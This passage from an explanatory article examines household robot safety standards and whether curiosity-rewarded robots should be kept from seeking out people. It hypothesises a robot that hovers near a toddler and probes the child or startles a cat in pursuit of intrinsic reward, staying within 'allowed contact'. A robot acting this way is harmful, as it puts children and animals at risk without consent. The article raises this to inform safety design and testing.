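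The scope of the first edition (ISO, 2014) mainly concerned hazards to people but included domestic animals "where appropriate". The scope statement in the 2024 draft mentions only human safety, again as its primary concern. Manufacturers could still choose to protect pets, but the new wording gives them less of a prompt to do so.

The draft refers designers to other standards for figures such as how fast parts of the human body approach a machine, which help determine how far away a safeguard must be. A footnote tells designers to consider whether those figures suit the robot's intended users, especially children and elderly people. A distance limit that gives an adult time to step aside may not protect a toddler who falls towards the robot.

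Both versions exclude robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour. That limit is about four times the walking speed 1X gives for NEO, so it is little help in deciding how fast a robot should move near a child. The draft defines a hazardous speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk, and allows that speed to be measured relative to another point. A robot moving slowly towards a running toddler could therefore reach a hazardous speed.

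The draft also defines allowed contact as any contact the manufacturer permits. For a curious robot, a more useful test would be whether the person being touched permits it. If the manufacturer allowed light touches on the arm, the robot could probe a toddler all day using only allowed contact. Hovering seems to fit naturally under the draft's separate clauses on mental stress and autonomous decisions.

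Under ISO's companion document on test methods, manufacturers decide which tests a robot needs based on their own risk assessments. If a manufacturer doesn't consider that the robot might seek out a child, the tests may not cover that behavior.

More standards are on the way. VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) is a draft standard that covers foreseeable hazards to "all persons", and the public could object to it until 15 July 2026. According to ZDNet Korea, a standard for robots that have to balance is due around May 2028, but it covers industrial robots. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology.

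### Is a robot that ignores people more dangerous?

One objection to most of these limits is that they could leave the robot ignorant of the beings it most needs to predict. When a toddler glances between a ball and a parent, a model that could read the glance perfectly would typically be wrong about the child's next step by 5 centimetres, while a model that couldn't would be wrong by about 30 centimetres. A robot with the worse model is more likely to hit the child if it passes at the same distance and speed.

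Research on robot safety partly supports the objection. Sárosi identifies a recent trend toward using several kinds of sensor to anticipate and avoid collisions. A robot that can anticipate a child's next step can move out of the way sooner. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the agents that fixated on noise were also the worst at predicting the other spheres.

A robot can partly make up for bad predictions by moving slowly and leaving more room. But a narrow hallway may not have more room, and a robot that stops whenever a child is in sight won't get much done. Caution also doesn't help if the robot stops in the wrong place, such as behind someone about to step backwards.

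But the objection is about what the world model learns, while most of the limits are on what the robot is rewarded for or allowed to do. A designer can leave the toddler out of r_int and still train the world model on every camera image of the toddler. The robot would then learn about the child while folding towels, but would get no reward for moving closer to learn more. If the designer also removed people from the training images, for example to protect their privacy, the objection would apply in full.

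The robot could learn about people without pursuing them. It could watch from its charging station, or its makers could train it on recordings from households that agreed to supply them. A parent could supervise short sessions in which the robot moves its arm while the child is nearby, and end them if the child gets upset. Adults can consent for themselves and parents for their children, but visitors may not know that the robot is learning from them, and a cat can refuse only by walking away.

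Passive learning has a serious gap, however, because recordings of a cat in a home without a robot don't show how often that cat bolts when a robot beeps. Recordings of other cats with robots would help, but cats differ. Testing the cat directly would disturb it and still give an imprecise estimate. If the owner allowed 20 supervised beeps and the cat bolted after half of them, the estimated probability would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Ordinary chores would provide more examples without extra disturbance, but only of the sounds and movements that the chores require.

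A model trained on recordings of a crawling baby also needs new data when the baby starts to walk, so the robot has to keep learning for as long as it is in the child's home. In Figure's trials, recordings of people helped a robot do chores, but the trials didn't test whether such recordings also help a robot predict what a toddler will do.

None of the experiments described so far tested whether passive learning is good enough to keep people safe. Researchers could train one world model on recordings and ordinary chores, and another on close, supervised interaction. They could then steer the same robot past adult volunteers, and later past children with a parent present, and compare how well each model predicts what people do. If the two models predicted about equally well, leaving people out of the reward would reduce safety only slightly. If the passive model predicted much worse when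 people reacted to the robot, designers would have to decide how much supervised contact to allow.
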